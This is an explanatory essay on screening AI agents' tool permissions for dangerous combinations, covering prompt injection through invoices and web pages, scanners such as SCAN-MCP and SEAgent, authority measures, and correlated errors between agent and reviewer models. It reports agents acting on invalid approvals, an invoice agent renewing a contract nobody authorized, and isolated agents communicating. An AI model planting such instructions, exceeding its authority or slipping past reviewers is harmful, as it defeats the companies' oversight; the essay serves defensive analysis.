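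Neither the 2025 announcements nor Agent Scan's documentation reports how many toxic flows the software misses or how many of its alarms are false. Zha and colleagues left Agent Scan out of their comparison of scanners because it examines installed configurations, and they were testing programs that read source code. A company can run a small test by setting up an agent with a known conflict, such as the inbox and email, and checking that the scanner reports it. Snyk supplies a deliberately vulnerable server for demonstrations, but a company would learn more from a test with its own tools.

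### Where labels go wrong

A tool's description may not contain enough information to label it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a language model summarized a tool as a unified search over multiple connected data sources. The original description listed these as public websites and scholarly databases, so the tool needed the label for untrusted input. A reviewer who had only the summary might wonder whether the sources included the company's own files, which would make the tool a source of private data as well.

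Language models seem to label descriptions fairly well. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the model assigned 98.0% of the labels that human reviewers considered correct, and the reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the labels it assigned. It assigned the most unnecessary labels for outbound channels, where the reviewers agreed with 81.1%. In a first screen, unnecessary labels are less of a problem than missing ones, because a person can remove an extra label but may never notice that one is missing.

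However, the reviewers worked from the same descriptions and could see the model's reasoning, so these figures measure agreement about what the descriptions mean, not whether the tools behaved as described. The researchers' later tests confirmed the labels of far fewer tools.

Checking labels by hand took the reviewers an average of 21 seconds per tool. A company with six tools, or even 60, has time to spend several minutes on each and test it with fake data.

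Some labels depend on facts that no description contains. The table above treats the vendor file as private but trustworthy. If new suppliers fill in their own names, addresses and notes on a web form, an attacker could register as a supplier and put an instruction in the notes. The vendor file would then also be a source of untrusted input and form a new toxic pair with email. Removing the inbox, the web and the editing of bank details would clear the original four pairs but not this one.

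The payment tool could also be an outbound channel. If it lets the agent write a reference that appears on the recipient's bank statement, the agent can send out a little data with every payment. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* counts an agent's ordinary replies as an outbound channel if the person asking is untrusted. An agent that answers suppliers in a chat window therefore has an outbound channel even without an email tool.

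The labels also don't show how broad a permission's scope is. "Read inbox" might mean the mailbox that receives invoices or every mailbox in the company, and a leak from the second would be far worse. Microsoft describes how scopes grow. A team gives an agent a broad read role because the first task only needs reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than it intended. Few teams later narrow the role.

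Tools can also change after approval. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update, and recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. Agent Scan warns the user if a tool's description has changed, which might mean somebody has swapped a harmless tool for a malicious one. But the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its description. A company that relies on such a tool needs either a version of the code that doesn't change or a guard that works whatever the tool does.

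### Labeling tools from their code

Reading a tool's code avoids some of these problems. Zha and colleagues' scanner, SCAN-MCP, finds the code behind each tool on a server. A language model then identifies where that code takes in untrusted data and where it does something dangerous, such as running a command. For every ordered pair of tools, the model also judges whether the first could pass data to the second, for instance by writing a file that the second reads. Finally, ordinary software rules select chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end with a dangerous operation.

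On a sample of 100 servers, the scanner produced 150 reports, and the researchers reproduced the harm in 124 of them. Without the filters that check the model's proposals, it produced 519 reports, of which they confirmed 168, including all of the original 124. The filters removed 325 reports that the researchers could not confirm, but also 44 real problems, eight of which involved chains of tools. Companies make the same trade-off when they filter out false conflicts in accounting systems, but here the researchers measured how many real problems the filters removed.

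SCAN-MCP also has gaps that a user might not notice. It left out 10.7% of the tools in the full collection because it could not find their code. It also analyzes each server separately, so if the accounts-payable agent's inbox and web tools came from different servers, the scanner would not check for a chain between them.

A scanner may even give a server a good score because it can't read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The first, which read the code, found problems in both servers written in Python but in none of the seven written in JavaScript, because it could not analyze that language properly. It gave one malicious JavaScript server a risk score of 0. The second method, which ran the servers in isolation, caught all seven and gave that same server a score of 60.7 out of 100. A screening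 report should therefore list the tools that the scanner failed to analyze, and the reviewer should treat them as having every label until somebody checks.

### Tracking what the agent has read

A company can use software that enforces a dynamic rule, stopping the agent only when it begins a dangerous sequence of actions, instead of applying a static rule before deployment. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a system, SEAgent, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*.

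SEAgent also starts with labels that people or software assign in advance. Each tool gets five:

- what it acts on (local data, something external or a physical device)
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its output is trustworthy
- whether its output is personal

While the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of the tools the agent has used and the information passed between them. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks the graph against a set of policies to decide whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

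One policy blocks any write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read untrustworthy external material. Another blocks the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. Two more cover untrustworthy databases and untrustworthy agents.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. No attack from either collection succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.14% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. These results are strong, but they depend on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people then checked. The researchers had also written the policies for the kinds of attack in the tests.

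To measure false alarms, Ji and colleagues gave SEAgent ordinary tasks with no attack. It blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and two (5.13%) of those that needed three or more. In both blocked tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that labeling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such alarms. It would, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's edit affect the health records.

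The protection may also make the agent somewhat less accurate. In a version of the test that used SEAgent's memory system, the protected agent's tool calls were correct 68% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. All of the loss came from tasks that needed two tools, where accuracy fell from 74% to 50%.

SEAgent's memory system clears both the graph and the agent's memory after each request, which avoids two problems that any such tracker faces. If it kept the graph forever, a web search on Monday would block an unrelated sensitive action on Friday. If it erased only the graph, an instruction hidden in the search results could take effect later with no visible connection to its source. When a later request needs something from an earlier one, SEAgent restores that item along with the record of where it came from.

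### What tracking would change for the accounts-payable agent

Tracking would help with some of the accounts-payable agent's work, such as scheduling the monthly rent payment using only the vendor file. A permission screen would flag the agent because it can also access the inbox, but SEAgent would allow the payment because the agent read nothing untrustworthy while handling that request.

Invoices are harder to handle because the agent's job requires the dangerous sequence. If the reviewer labels the inbox as an untrustworthy external source, SEAgent's first policy would deny every payment the agent tried to schedule after reading an invoice. The company could change the policy to ask a person each time, but this is the same guard that the permission screen called for.

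The person could also choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception for that sequence of tools. Somebody with 40 invoices to approve might well do so, so an independent person should approve each exception, as with changes to an accounting rule set.

SEAgent's policies can also miss a second route. The policy against leaks of personal data names only the tool for sending email. Suppose the agent read the vendor file and then fetched a web address containing a supplier's bank details. If the reviewer had labeled fetching a page as a reading operation, none of the four policies would match. The permission screen would have flagged the combination of web access and the vendor file before deployment. Ji and colleagues describe their policies as a baseline for users to extend, and a company could easily add the missing policy, but someone would first have to notice the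 route.

Even a safe sequence of tools can have a harmful result if an attacker changes the details. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a defense that fixes the order of an agent's tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent used the planned tools in the planned order and gave the attacker access. If an agent is told to pay an invoice to the account printed on it, an attacker could redirect the payment in the same way, so the payment system should accept only accounts already in the vendor file.

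An agent can take a harmful action even without an attacker or a forbidden combination of permissions. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the amount is within its limit, but nobody has authorized it to commit the company to a new contract. To prevent this, the company has to narrow the payment tool itself, for example by having it reject any payment that doesn't match an approved purchase order.

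## Does dividing the tools among several agents remove the danger?

When an auditor finds a clerk who can both create vendors and pay them, the usual remedy is to give one task to somebody else. A company could likewise split its accounts-payable agent in two, so that one agent reads the inbox and drafts payment requests and the other has the payment tool. Neither agent would have a toxic combination, so a screen that examined one agent at a time would pass both.

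Dividing duties works for clerks because the second clerk has a separate login, separate information and separate judgment. Two agents may have none of these. If they use the same account, each can do whatever the other can. If the first agent forwards the full text of an invoice, any instruction planted in it reaches the second. If both run on the same language model, an invoice that fools one may well fool the other. They may also have the same owner, who can change both agents' instructions.

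### The smallest group that can act

*AuthorityLens* offers a way to count how many principals an action really needs. For each outcome, such as a payment reaching a client's account, the analyst looks for minimal groups of principals that can bring it about. As with a minimal toxic combination, every member of such a group is necessary.

In the banking example, a client is owed compensation. In system A, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody can pay the client. In system B, the case handler can pay the client directly, so the minimal group has one member. In system C, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve it, so the minimal group has two members.

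*AuthorityLens* derives three measures from these groups:

- **System authority** is the share of the listed outcomes that at least one group can bring about.
- **Authority separation** is the size of the smallest group for each achievable outcome, averaged over those outcomes.
- **Principal authority** measures how much one principal can do. For each outcome, the principal scores 1/d, where *d* is the size of the smallest minimal group that includes them, or 0 if there is no such group. The measure is the average score over all the listed outcomes.

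If paying the client is the only outcome on the list, the three banks score as follows:

| System | System authority | Authority separation | Case handler | Payment reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Undefined | 0 | None |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Moving from A to B lets the bank do something new. Moving from B to C adds no ability, but the case handler now needs the reviewer's agreement.

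### What three coding agents can do

The researchers applied these measures to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and a third coding agent, OpenCode, in 13 configurations. They drew up a list of 599 outcomes, including reading private information, changing files, granting access and deploying software. They then inspected each product's code and ran experiments in simulated environments to find out which principals each outcome needed. These are the results for nine of the configurations:

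| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Need one principal | Need two | Need three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |
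| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 |

Giving Codex full access adds only two outcomes, changing a password and activating a group. But it also lets the agent bring about 279 outcomes alone that used to need a second principal. A reviewer who only compared lists of what Codex can do in each mode would miss this, the main effect of the setting.

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts file editing, but an agent in it can still reach the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, all of them with one principal, because the restriction covers only one way of editing files. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A reviewer can therefore learn very little from a mode's name about what the agent can do in it.

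The counts apply only to particular versions of the products, and they give every outcome equal weight, so reading a minor file counts as much as deploying software. The researchers may also have missed some routes. A missed route could only reduce the number of principals an outcome requires, so an outcome listed as needing two might really need one.

### Copied and divided authority

Adding an agent can either copy authority or divide it. If the company gives a second agent the same payment tool as the first, it copies the authority. Each agent can then pay alone, so there are two minimal groups of one, and each agent scores 1 for that outcome. If the second agent must instead approve every payment that the first proposes, the company divides the authority, so there is one minimal group of two, and each agent scores 1/2.

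It is easy to copy an agent's permissions by accident. When Codex asks the user for approval, its main assistant scores (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. The assistant can create further assistants, which inherit its permissions and also score 0.764 each. Creating more assistants doesn't raise the number of principals needed for any outcome, but it gives the company more agents that an attacker could hijack.

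Giving the agents different jobs doesn't necessarily divide the authority either. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant to explore a codebase, yet it can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. The authority of Gemini's Investigator fits its role more closely. It can only read, so it scores 0.115 without model review.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system designed to divide authority, in which an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. In one suggested arrangement, one agent builds a program but can't run it, and another runs the program but can't change it. The runner identifies the program by a digest, a fingerprint calculated from its exact contents. A hijacked builder could still write a harmful program, which the runner would run, so the design requires an approval step between them that covers only those exact contents. The arrangement's safety then depends on the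 judgment of whoever gives the approval.

### Two agents, one set of credentials

An approval rule also depends on who controls the credentials. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a principal as an independent holder of a credential, so the number of principals may differ from the number of agents. In their example, an employee claims a $100 expense that nobody has approved, and the company's policy requires signatures from any two of three principals. An attacker must control at least two of them to produce a valid approval.

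Zhu and colleagues define an action's authority cut as the size of the smallest group that can authorize it, which here is two. That number holds only if each signer keeps their own credential and nobody can forge or share it. If two of the signing agents take their keys from the same password store, an attacker can get both signatures by breaking into that store alone, even though the policy still lists three signers.

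The tool also has to check the signatures itself, because models vary widely in how often they act on invalid approvals. Zhu and colleagues gave models invalid approvals in a test with 48 tasks. Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action anyway in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. None of these requests succeeded, because the tool rejected every invalid approval.

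Such a check can't catch a false claim if the approval itself is valid. It may also prevent useful work. In another experiment, under the two-of-three rule, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true.

### Influence from one agent to another

Even agents with separate credentials usually have to pass work to each other. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which. The map has an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. First, U must be able to write to something V reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. Parisel treats messaging as two-way because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through its replies. Second, U's possible influence on V must reach a threshold, θ, which the company chooses.

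Parisel measures the possible influence by how far apart the agents' permissions lie in the organization. The distance between two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organization at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the resources' sensitivity. When U writes to something V reads, U's influence is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For agents that exchange messages, the calculation covers all their permissions.

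In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests a release and another decides whether to allow it. The requester writes evidence to a queue that the decider reads. The requester can also write a market-risk report in Finance, and the decider can read a deployment policy in Engineering. The smallest unit containing both is Operations, at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the requester's influence on the decider is 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875. The decider writes only its decision, and everything the requester reads is in the same division of Finance, at depth 3, so the decider's influence on the requester is 1.75 × 2^−7, or about 0.014.

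The example sets θ at 0.21875, so the map has an arrow from the requester to the decider but none back. The method flags the pair because the requester can influence the agent that controls its access. It also flags any agent that can both influence another agent and approve that agent's access. A third test detects influence that connects areas the company wants to keep apart, such as production systems and financial controls. All three tests follow chains of arrows, so they can detect influence that passes through an intermediate agent.

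The warning depends heavily on the threshold θ. At θ = 0.25, the arrow and its warning would disappear even though the agents hadn't changed. The method could also miss the two accounts-payable agents. If all their resources are in Finance, at depth 2, the largest possible influence is 2 × 2^−5 = 0.0625, well below the example's threshold. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary access controls. To include them in the map, a company would have to lower θ and review many more arrows.

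An arrow on the map means that data or orders could pass between two agents, not that any did. The map can also miss connections if the company's list of channels is incomplete. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

Sending work through more agents adds little protection if they only forward it. Zhu and colleagues sent identical messages to four models by different routes through other agents. None of 27 comparisons showed a change of at least ten percentage points that they could distinguish from chance. When the agents in between could rewrite the message, some routes made a large difference, but none did so in more than two models.

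### Is a second model an independent reviewer?

Many systems use one model to approve another's actions. In one of its modes, Codex sends approval requests to a reviewing agent called Guardian, which runs on a dedicated model, instead of to the user. *AuthorityLens* gives this mode the same scores for system authority and authority separation as the mode in which the user reviews requests, because it counts every reviewer as a separate principal, however independent or careful that reviewer is. Guardian can also bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself, 104 of which involve only reading. An auditor would want to know why a reviewer needs the other 30.

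The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose an agent accepts 10% of false invoices and its reviewer accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false invoices. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found between models' written answers, both accept 2.1%, or about four times as many. If the agent accepted every false invoice that the reviewer accepted, both would accept 5%, the same share as the reviewer alone.

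Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models that graded others tended to overrate those less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. This suggests that a reviewer may miss an agent's mistakes if both run on the same model.

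Choosing a reviewer from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using classifiers that infer the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families cut the correlation within pairs from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A reviewer from a different family may share fewer of the agent's errors but make more of its own, so its accuracy matters at least as much as which company made it.

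Adding more reviewers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.391, so by the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) for *k* judges, the nine provided the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With the same correlation, an agent and one reviewer would provide about 1.4 votes.

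People also share errors, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

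None of these studies tested a reviewer checking an agent's payments. They used exam questions, forecasts and short classification tasks, and many of the models are no longer current. They also measured ordinary mistakes, whereas a planted instruction could make the two models' errors more correlated, because an attacker can write it to fool both, or less correlated if the reviewer never sees it.

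If the accounts-payable reviewer reads the invoice, it is exposed to the same planted instruction as the agent. The company could reduce this risk by showing the reviewer only the supplier's number, the amount and the matching purchase order, all taken directly from company records. Even if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, the attacker would then have much less opportunity to give it instructions.

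Some checks, such as matching a payment's account to the vendor file, need only ordinary software, which an invoice's wording can't manipulate. Such software can't determine whether the supplier did the work, so someone still has to confirm that. A person won't share the model's particular weaknesses, but *AuthorityLens* notes that human approvers accept most of the permission requests they receive.

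## Could a screen ever find every dangerous combination?

A screen can find every combination on its list, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete. Computer scientists have proved that some related problems are very hard and that others have no general solution. A permission screen can often answer a simpler question, which makes these proofs less of an obstacle.

### Matching permissions against a list

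Suppose a company has a list of toxic combinations B₁, B₂, …, Bₘ, and P is an agent's permission set. The agent fails the screen if P contains every permission in at least one combination (Bᵢ ⊆ P for some *i*). A computer only has to go through the list once, so checking even a hundred thousand combinations takes very little time.

The list needs only the minimal toxic combinations. For the accounts-payable agent, four pairs are enough to identify 40 toxic subsets of its tools. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that such a list is enough for any system where adding a capability never takes another away. In such a system, every subset of a safe set is safe, and every unsafe set contains a minimal unsafe one. Joining two safe sets can still produce an unsafe one, so a company that has approved two agents can't assume that one agent can safely have both sets of tools.

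Even a list of minimal combinations could be very long. If every set of 10 tools out of 20 were toxic and no smaller set was, the list would have 184,756 entries. In practice, most known combinations have two or three members, and one rule can cover a whole class of tools.

### When one permission makes another safer

Listing only minimal combinations works if adding a permission never makes an agent safer. Suppose an agent can read invoices and pay them. Giving it access to the vendor file would let it compare the account number on each invoice with the vendor's real one, so it might make fewer wrong payments. A reviewer who tested only this larger set of permissions might wrongly conclude that the smaller set was safe too. Somebody could then remove the agent's access to the vendor file and make the agent more dangerous.

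The reviewer can avoid this problem by asking what the agent could do, instead of what it will probably do. A hijacked agent could skip the comparison, so being able to read the vendor file doesn't rule out any of the harm. If the payment tool itself rejects any account that isn't in the vendor file, that does rule out some of the harm, but the reviewer should record it as a limit on the payment tool, not as a benefit of reading the file.

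### Can a small group complete the whole task?

A company may want a sensitive task to require at least *k* principals. No group of *k* − 1 principals should then hold all the permissions the task needs. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, proves that checking whether this condition holds is hard in the worst case.

In one example, a purchase needs four permissions: ordering goods, recording the invoice, confirming that the goods have arrived and authorizing payment. The company wants at least three people to take part. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, Bob can order goods and record invoices, and Carl can only order goods. Nobody can both order goods and authorize payments, so all three would pass a screen for that pair. But Alice and Bob together have all four permissions, so they can complete the purchase without a third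 person.

Finding such a group is a form of the set cover problem, which asks whether a given number of sets from a collection can together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the task's permissions, each person's permissions form a set, and the number of sets to choose is k − 1. Li and colleagues showed how to turn any set cover problem into this check. A method that always did the check quickly would therefore solve every set cover problem quickly, and nobody knows of a method that can do that.

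The check is coNP-complete. If a company's permissions are unsafe, somebody can prove it by naming a dangerous group, and anyone can confirm the proof by adding up the group's permissions. No known method gives an equally short proof whenever the permissions are safe.

The check is often easy in practice. If k = 2, the software only has to examine each person separately. With 1,000 people, it has to check 499,500 pairs for k = 3 and about 41 billion groups of four for k = 5. But a company with 20 agents has only 4,845 groups of four. A short list of permissions also helps, because the software can treat people with the same relevant permissions as interchangeable. A task that involves four permissions has at most 2⁴ = 16 kinds of participant, however many people work for the company.

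Hard cases may still occur in real systems. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan and Ray, 2025) studies a similar problem in next-generation access control, which grants permissions based on the attributes of users and resources. The paper finds that the problem is coNP-complete under mild assumptions, and that real examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed its own algorithm close to the worst case.

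### Mutually exclusive roles

Companies can avoid checking groups of people by forbidding any one person from holding certain roles together. Software can test this quickly by counting each person's roles. Suppose a purchase needs the roles Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, and the company wants at least three people to take part. It can forbid anyone from holding more than one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, so that filling those roles takes three people.

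This rule is stricter than the company's aim. Suppose one person holds Warehouse and Accounting, another holds Engineering and a third holds Finance. No two people have all four roles, so a purchase still takes three people, but the first person breaks the rule. Li and colleagues proved that rules of this type can't exactly match the aim when *k* is more than 2 but less than the number of roles. A company screening its agents might accept some unnecessary restrictions to keep the check simple.

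Somebody also has to check that the rules achieve the aim. If one role contains all four permissions, keeping the roles apart achieves nothing. This check is also coNP-complete, but the company only has to repeat it when the roles change, not whenever somebody joins or changes jobs. There are usually far fewer roles than people. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. They also show how to convert the check into a form that existing logic software handles well.

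Rules that apply only to the permissions held at one moment can miss a conflict that develops over time. In another of their examples, Bob orders some goods, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorize payments. He never has both permissions at once, but he can approve payment for his own order. A company that swaps an agent's tools partway through a task could create the same problem. So could a company that enforces its rules only within a session, since an agent could prepare a payment in one session and approve it in the next.

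### What could an agent come to hold?

The checks above take everyone's permissions as given. Saltzer and Schroeder asked a harder question about O'Hara, which was whether a user could gain access through a series of changes. A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

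Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might have access to. Each cell lists the rights the user or program has over that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that doesn't yet have it.

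The proof uses this table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each row represents one square of the tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one step of the computation, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new row. A certain right appears only if the machine reaches its final state and halts. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will halt, so none can predict for every table whether this right will appear.

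This doesn't rule out answering the question for a particular system. If no command can create anything, the table can't grow, and an algorithm can in principle examine every state the table could reach. Harrison and colleagues showed that this restricted problem is still very hard in the worst case. But according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder that same year presented a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

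Restricted cases can be tricky too. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in a 1976 proof about systems whose commands each perform a single operation. The proof wrongly assumed that these systems were monotonic. Monotonicity is also the property that justifies listing only minimal toxic combinations.

The question is much easier to answer for an agent if none of its tools can create accounts, start other agents or change permissions. Such an agent can't expand its own access, although somebody else might expand it. Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving trusted people out of the table before asking what could go wrong. Otherwise the answer may only be that an administrator could grant the access, which is true of almost any system.

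If an agent can gain access, a reviewer can use a simpler model like Spera's. Each rule describes which capabilities together produce another, and the agent never loses a capability. The software starts with the agent's tools, adds whatever the rules allow, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

Suppose an agent can submit access requests, approve them and send email. It could get the payroll records by approving its own request, then leak them by email. The software would find this combination even though payroll isn't named in any of the three tools.

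Rules with several requirements seem to be common in agents' ordinary work. Spera examined 900 task records from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. The records did not involve attacks, so they don't show how often such steps cause harm.

### Does the halting problem rule out screening?

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on trust and authorization in agents, applies a similar argument to agents' behavior. It describes a hypothetical agent instructed to simulate a certain Turing machine and to carry out a forbidden deletion only if the machine halts. A program that could always determine whether an agent was safe could also determine whether any Turing machine halts, which no program can do. The survey concludes that static access control can't govern agents.

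I think this conclusion is too strong. The proof shows that no program can judge every possible agent correctly, but a permission screen doesn't have to be that accurate. It can ignore the agent's instructions and treat the agent as able to call any of its tools, in any order and with any input. The imaginary agent then fails the screen if it has a tool that can perform the deletion, whether or not the machine halts. If it has no way to perform the deletion, it correctly passes.

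This approach is called over-approximation, because it treats more behavior as possible than the agent would produce. Its drawback is false alarms. If the machine never halts, the agent is harmless, but the screen rejects it anyway. Companies will see false alarms often, since many useful agents have tools that they could misuse but never would. The approach also depends on a complete account of what each tool can do.

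The survey's argument is stronger against a screen meant to predict how an agent will use a permission it needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has permission to read email and might use it to summarize meeting notes or to search for password-reset links. A permission screen can show that both are possible, but not which the agent will do.

Another way around the halting problem is to limit how many steps the software considers. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, modeled an agent that could list calendar events, change them and send email. Their software explored every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private information when the agent was unrestricted, but found none when the agent had restrictions, such as having to ask the user before sending private data. The restricted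 agent could still reschedule events and notify people. These results are preliminary and come from a model of the tools, so they don't show that the real tools would behave as modeled.

### Combinations nobody has listed

A screen can only match a combination that somebody has described, either directly or through a general rule. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 49.9 tools in 20 popular open-source agent programs. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. At one minute each, a reviewer would need about 20 hours for the pairs and about eight 40-hour weeks for the triples. Adding one more tool would create 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples.

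A tool's danger also depends on the data it works with, which multiplies the combinations. If each of the 50 tools could work with three kinds of data, there would be 11,025 pairs and 529,200 triples to consider.

The data can change without any change in permissions. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user's calendar has a work meeting, and the user adds a conflicting appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent reschedules the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to coworkers. The trifecta rule wouldn't flag this combination of tools if only the user could add events, because the agent wouldn't read any untrusted content.

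Doshi and colleagues look for such problems with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use for aircraft and other complex systems. They list the people the agent affects, what each person values and how the agent could harm it. One possible harm is a loss of privacy, so the analyst looks for any way that private information could reach an email. This is quicker than considering every pair of tools, but somebody still has to think of the harm.

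### Software that proposes combinations

Network security researchers have long used attack graphs to find routes that nobody has listed. An analyst describes the steps an attacker could take, including what each step requires and achieves, and software joins them into chains. Parisel contrasts these graphs with the influence map described earlier, which flags exposure without showing that each step is feasible. An attack graph can reveal an unexpected chain, but only if somebody has described every step in it.

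ChainFuzzer applies a similar idea to the code of agents' tools. It starts with tools whose input can reach one of five kinds of dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then works backward, linking two tools if the output of one could become the input of the other, or if one can save something that the other later reads. This produces too many chains, so a language model discards those that don't make sense in a realistic task.

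ChainFuzzer found 2,388 candidate chains among 998 tools in the 20 programs. Further automated tests confirmed 365 vulnerabilities across 19 of the programs, and 302 of these vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. The tests triggered 140 of the 365 through outside content, such as a web page, and the rest through requests from a malicious user.

Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the proposed chains by hand and found that every link was real in 183 of them. The sampled chains averaged 3.7 links, so many probably involved four or five tools. There are more than 250 million ways to arrange five of 50 tools in order, but ChainFuzzer proposed only about 119 chains per program.

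The study doesn't measure how many dangerous chains ChainFuzzer missed. The language model may have discarded some, because an attacker can ask an agent to do things that no ordinary task would require. ChainFuzzer also looks only for its five kinds of operation, which don't include emailing private information or paying the wrong supplier, so it wouldn't look for the calendar leak or most of the harm an accounts-payable agent could do.

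Language models can also write lists of hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that carries out STPA. For every action in a system, the tool makes a model consider four ways in which the action could be unsafe, such as happening at the wrong time. The model must either describe the danger or explain why there is none, so it can't skip an action on the list. But the model also writes that list, and may leave some actions out.

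Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. In another test, Tetteh and colleagues had models analyze the tool itself and compared the results with two sets of safety principles they had already written. A stronger pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles in one set and all eight in the other, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and three. These figures are approximate because software counted a principle as recovered if certain wording appeared. The study didn't examine agents' permissions, but it suggests that a long list from a weak model could still omit a lot.

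### Estimating what a list has missed

A company could estimate how many dangerous combinations have been missed by having two reviewers work separately. Suppose one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's combinations, so perhaps their 30 are about half of all the combinations there are, which would make the total about 60. The two lists contain 50 different combinations, so about ten would be missing.

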